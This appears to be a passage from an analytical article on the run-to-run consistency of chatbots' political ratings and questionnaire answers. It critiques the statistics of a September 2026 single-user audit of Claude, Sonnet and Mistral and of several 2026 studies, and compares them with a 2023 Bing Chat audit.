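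This test assumes that the days are exchangeable if nothing changed. But the six days are close together, and a slow drift could also make neighbouring days look alike. A stricter test would keep the pattern of days intact and slide it along the month, but that allows only 29 positions, so the p-value couldn't fall below 0.034. The best evidence against a drift comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet said January again and both the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were went back to normal.

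**Mistral.** On 27 September, when the account moved to Mistral's new system, the "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. Comments on the actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average distance of the scores from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50. For five of the eight measures tested, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The switch was dated from the interface, not the scores, so an ordinary before-and-after test is fair.

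Mistral's noise floor was 0.66 points before the switch and 0.46 after it, so the whole-month average of 0.55 describes neither system.

**Claude Opus 5.** On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, the model's answers became noticeably more neutral at both high and maximum effort. The share of zero scores, normally between 0.2% and 2.5%, rose to 8% at high effort and 14% at maximum, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" became about twice as common in the comments. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic documented no change to the model's system prompt during this period, and the model gave the same training cutoff date every day.

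Splitting the month at the release date makes his significance tests fairer, but they still depend partly on what he noticed, because he had already seen the odd days just before that date. The correlation of 0.93 between the two settings' daily averages is more convincing, because he ran the settings in separate chats and ordinary sampling would not have linked them.

Sonnet gave the August date on three of Opus's five unusual days. Anthropic may have been changing several things that week, but the audit apparently used only one account per company, so it can't show whether other users got the same versions.

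### What the scores leave out

The 16,500 scores come from only 600 runs. Each run scored 40 actions or 15 reforms in one answer, so a model that gave cautious scores at the start of the list could have kept doing so to the end. With two runs a day, each service has 30 same-day pairs for any one action. Those pairs are enough to estimate an average over 40 actions, but they give only a rough estimate for any single action.

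When a chatbot refused or broke the required format, Vasilyev ran the prompt again, so the results leave out refusals, even though a voter might receive one. Most voters also ask whether a policy worked and read a few paragraphs, rather than asking for a whole number on a scale that defines +3 as roughly 10,000 to 50,000 lives. A model could give the same score twice but explain it with different facts, some of them wrong.

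### Questionnaires look stable because they average

Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, gave 11 chatbots and models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in French, 20 times each, mostly through the companies' web pages. The models had to answer each statement with only a number from 1 to 4. Claude refused, so it is missing from the results. Most of the others repeatedly landed in the same left-wing, socially liberal quarter of the test's chart.

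The choice of model reportedly explains 75% of the variance on the economic axis and 82% on the social one. These figures match the formula for a rank-based test, so they describe how the runs rank against one another rather than their scores. They also depend on which models are in the study. Adding one model with extreme views would raise the percentages without making any model more consistent.

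Hanna and Hanna also observe that most models' running averages settled within five to ten runs, though LLaMA 3.1 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek took longer on the economic axis. They take this as full support for their choice of 20 runs. But a running average always settles eventually, because each new run counts for less. The tenth run, for example, can move the average by only a tenth of the difference between that run's score and the previous average. A settled average therefore doesn't show that the model would produce the same average a week later.

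Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three questionnaires to 26 models ten times each, through an API at a temperature of 0.7. They measure volatility as the average distance between a model's runs and the centre of those runs. (This isn't a noise floor. If the runs scatter in a bell-shaped cloud, two of ten runs are on average about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the centre.)

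A separate experiment with seven of the models tested ten different introductions before the same statements. The choice of model explained 90% to 98% of the variance, and the choice of introduction explained less than 2%. The remaining 1.5% to 8%, which combines run-to-run variance with models' individual reactions to the introductions, exceeded the introduction's share on every reported axis.

A model's position on such a chart can be stable even when its answers are very unstable. Suppose a model chooses between two neighbouring options with equal probability on 20 of the 62 statements. Two runs will differ half the time on each of those statements, but the average over all 62 answers will typically move by only about 0.04 points on the four-point scale, because the random changes mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out for a voter who asks about only one of the 20 topics.

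Swings are larger in studies that report topics separately. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models divide a social budget for Spain and for Germany, six times each. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%. A single noise floor could not describe even Claude's answers on pensions, which were the steadiest of the four models' for Spain, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the least steady for Germany, with 3.8.

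Repeated runs in one language are also a poor guide to a model's answers in another. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, placed five models on the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, with repeated runs. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings in English reversed in the other languages, about as many as the five expected from shuffling the models at random. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the chart, but seldom mixed up the political personas the researchers had told the models to adopt. The two results are compatible if the personas were far apart and the models' own positions were close together.

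### Why 53% and under 1% are different quantities

The figures from 2023 and 2026 differ in almost every respect that could affect them.

| | Bing Chat, 2023 | Claude, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a difference | Any change among four accuracy codes | A positive score in one run and a negative one in the other |
| Which pairs | The most different of 18 same-chatbot pairs | The average over 30 days |
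| What the agent asked | One question per chat | 40 actions in one prompt |
| What the chatbot returned | Free text, which people then coded | A number and a short comment |
| Who asked | Two people at around the same time | One person, twice in a row |
| Topics | Claims that propagandists had spread | Well-known government actions |

The measured rate of disagreement between runs depends heavily on what counts as a difference. Two same-day runs of a Claude configuration had opposite signs less than 1% of the time, but their scores differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. If nearly all of the differences were a single point, the scores were unequal in roughly 27% to 39% of pairs. Counting any change as a difference, as the 2023 audit did, would therefore raise the rate for the same answers from under 1% to about a third.

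Counting only changes between "true" and "false" in the 2023 answers, and averaging over all pairs, would give a figure lower than 53%, perhaps much lower. That figure still wouldn't be comparable with the Claude figure, because the chatbots, questions and answer formats differ.

### Have chatbots become more consistent?

There is some evidence that newer models vary less from run to run. Hanna and Hanna gave all the models the same questionnaire and found the most variation in two older ones, LLaMA 3.1 and 3.3. The comparison is weak because they reached both through a third-party website whose settings could have added to the variation. Mistral's scores became steadier when it changed systems in September 2026, but that is evidence from only one service and one kind of task.

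Greater accuracy would also reduce variation automatically. When 64% of a chatbot's answers are fully true, as Perplexity's were in October 2023, two runs can differ on that code up to 46% of the time. At 96%, its rate in May 2024, the maximum is about 8%. A lower noise floor may only mean that a chatbot is wrong less often, while its remaining errors could be as unpredictable as before. To find out whether consistency itself has changed, an auditor should compare each noise floor with the highest value that the accuracy rate allows.

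Measuring a trend requires the same questions, codes and number of runs at both dates. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* comes close to meeting this requirement for Grok. Its author had collected conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and ran the same scripts on Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each type of user. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the first test question, which gave the author a baseline for comparing how often the two releases took sides. The author notes that the comparison was possible only because the earlier conversations and their scripts still existed.

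Someone could do the same with the 28 questions from 2023. Bard and Bing Chat have changed since then, but their original answers still exist, and most of the questions are about events whose correct description shouldn't have changed. Four new agents per chatbot would match the original design. With only 28 questions, an average difference of around 30% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the comparison could detect a fall from 30% to 10% but not to 25%.
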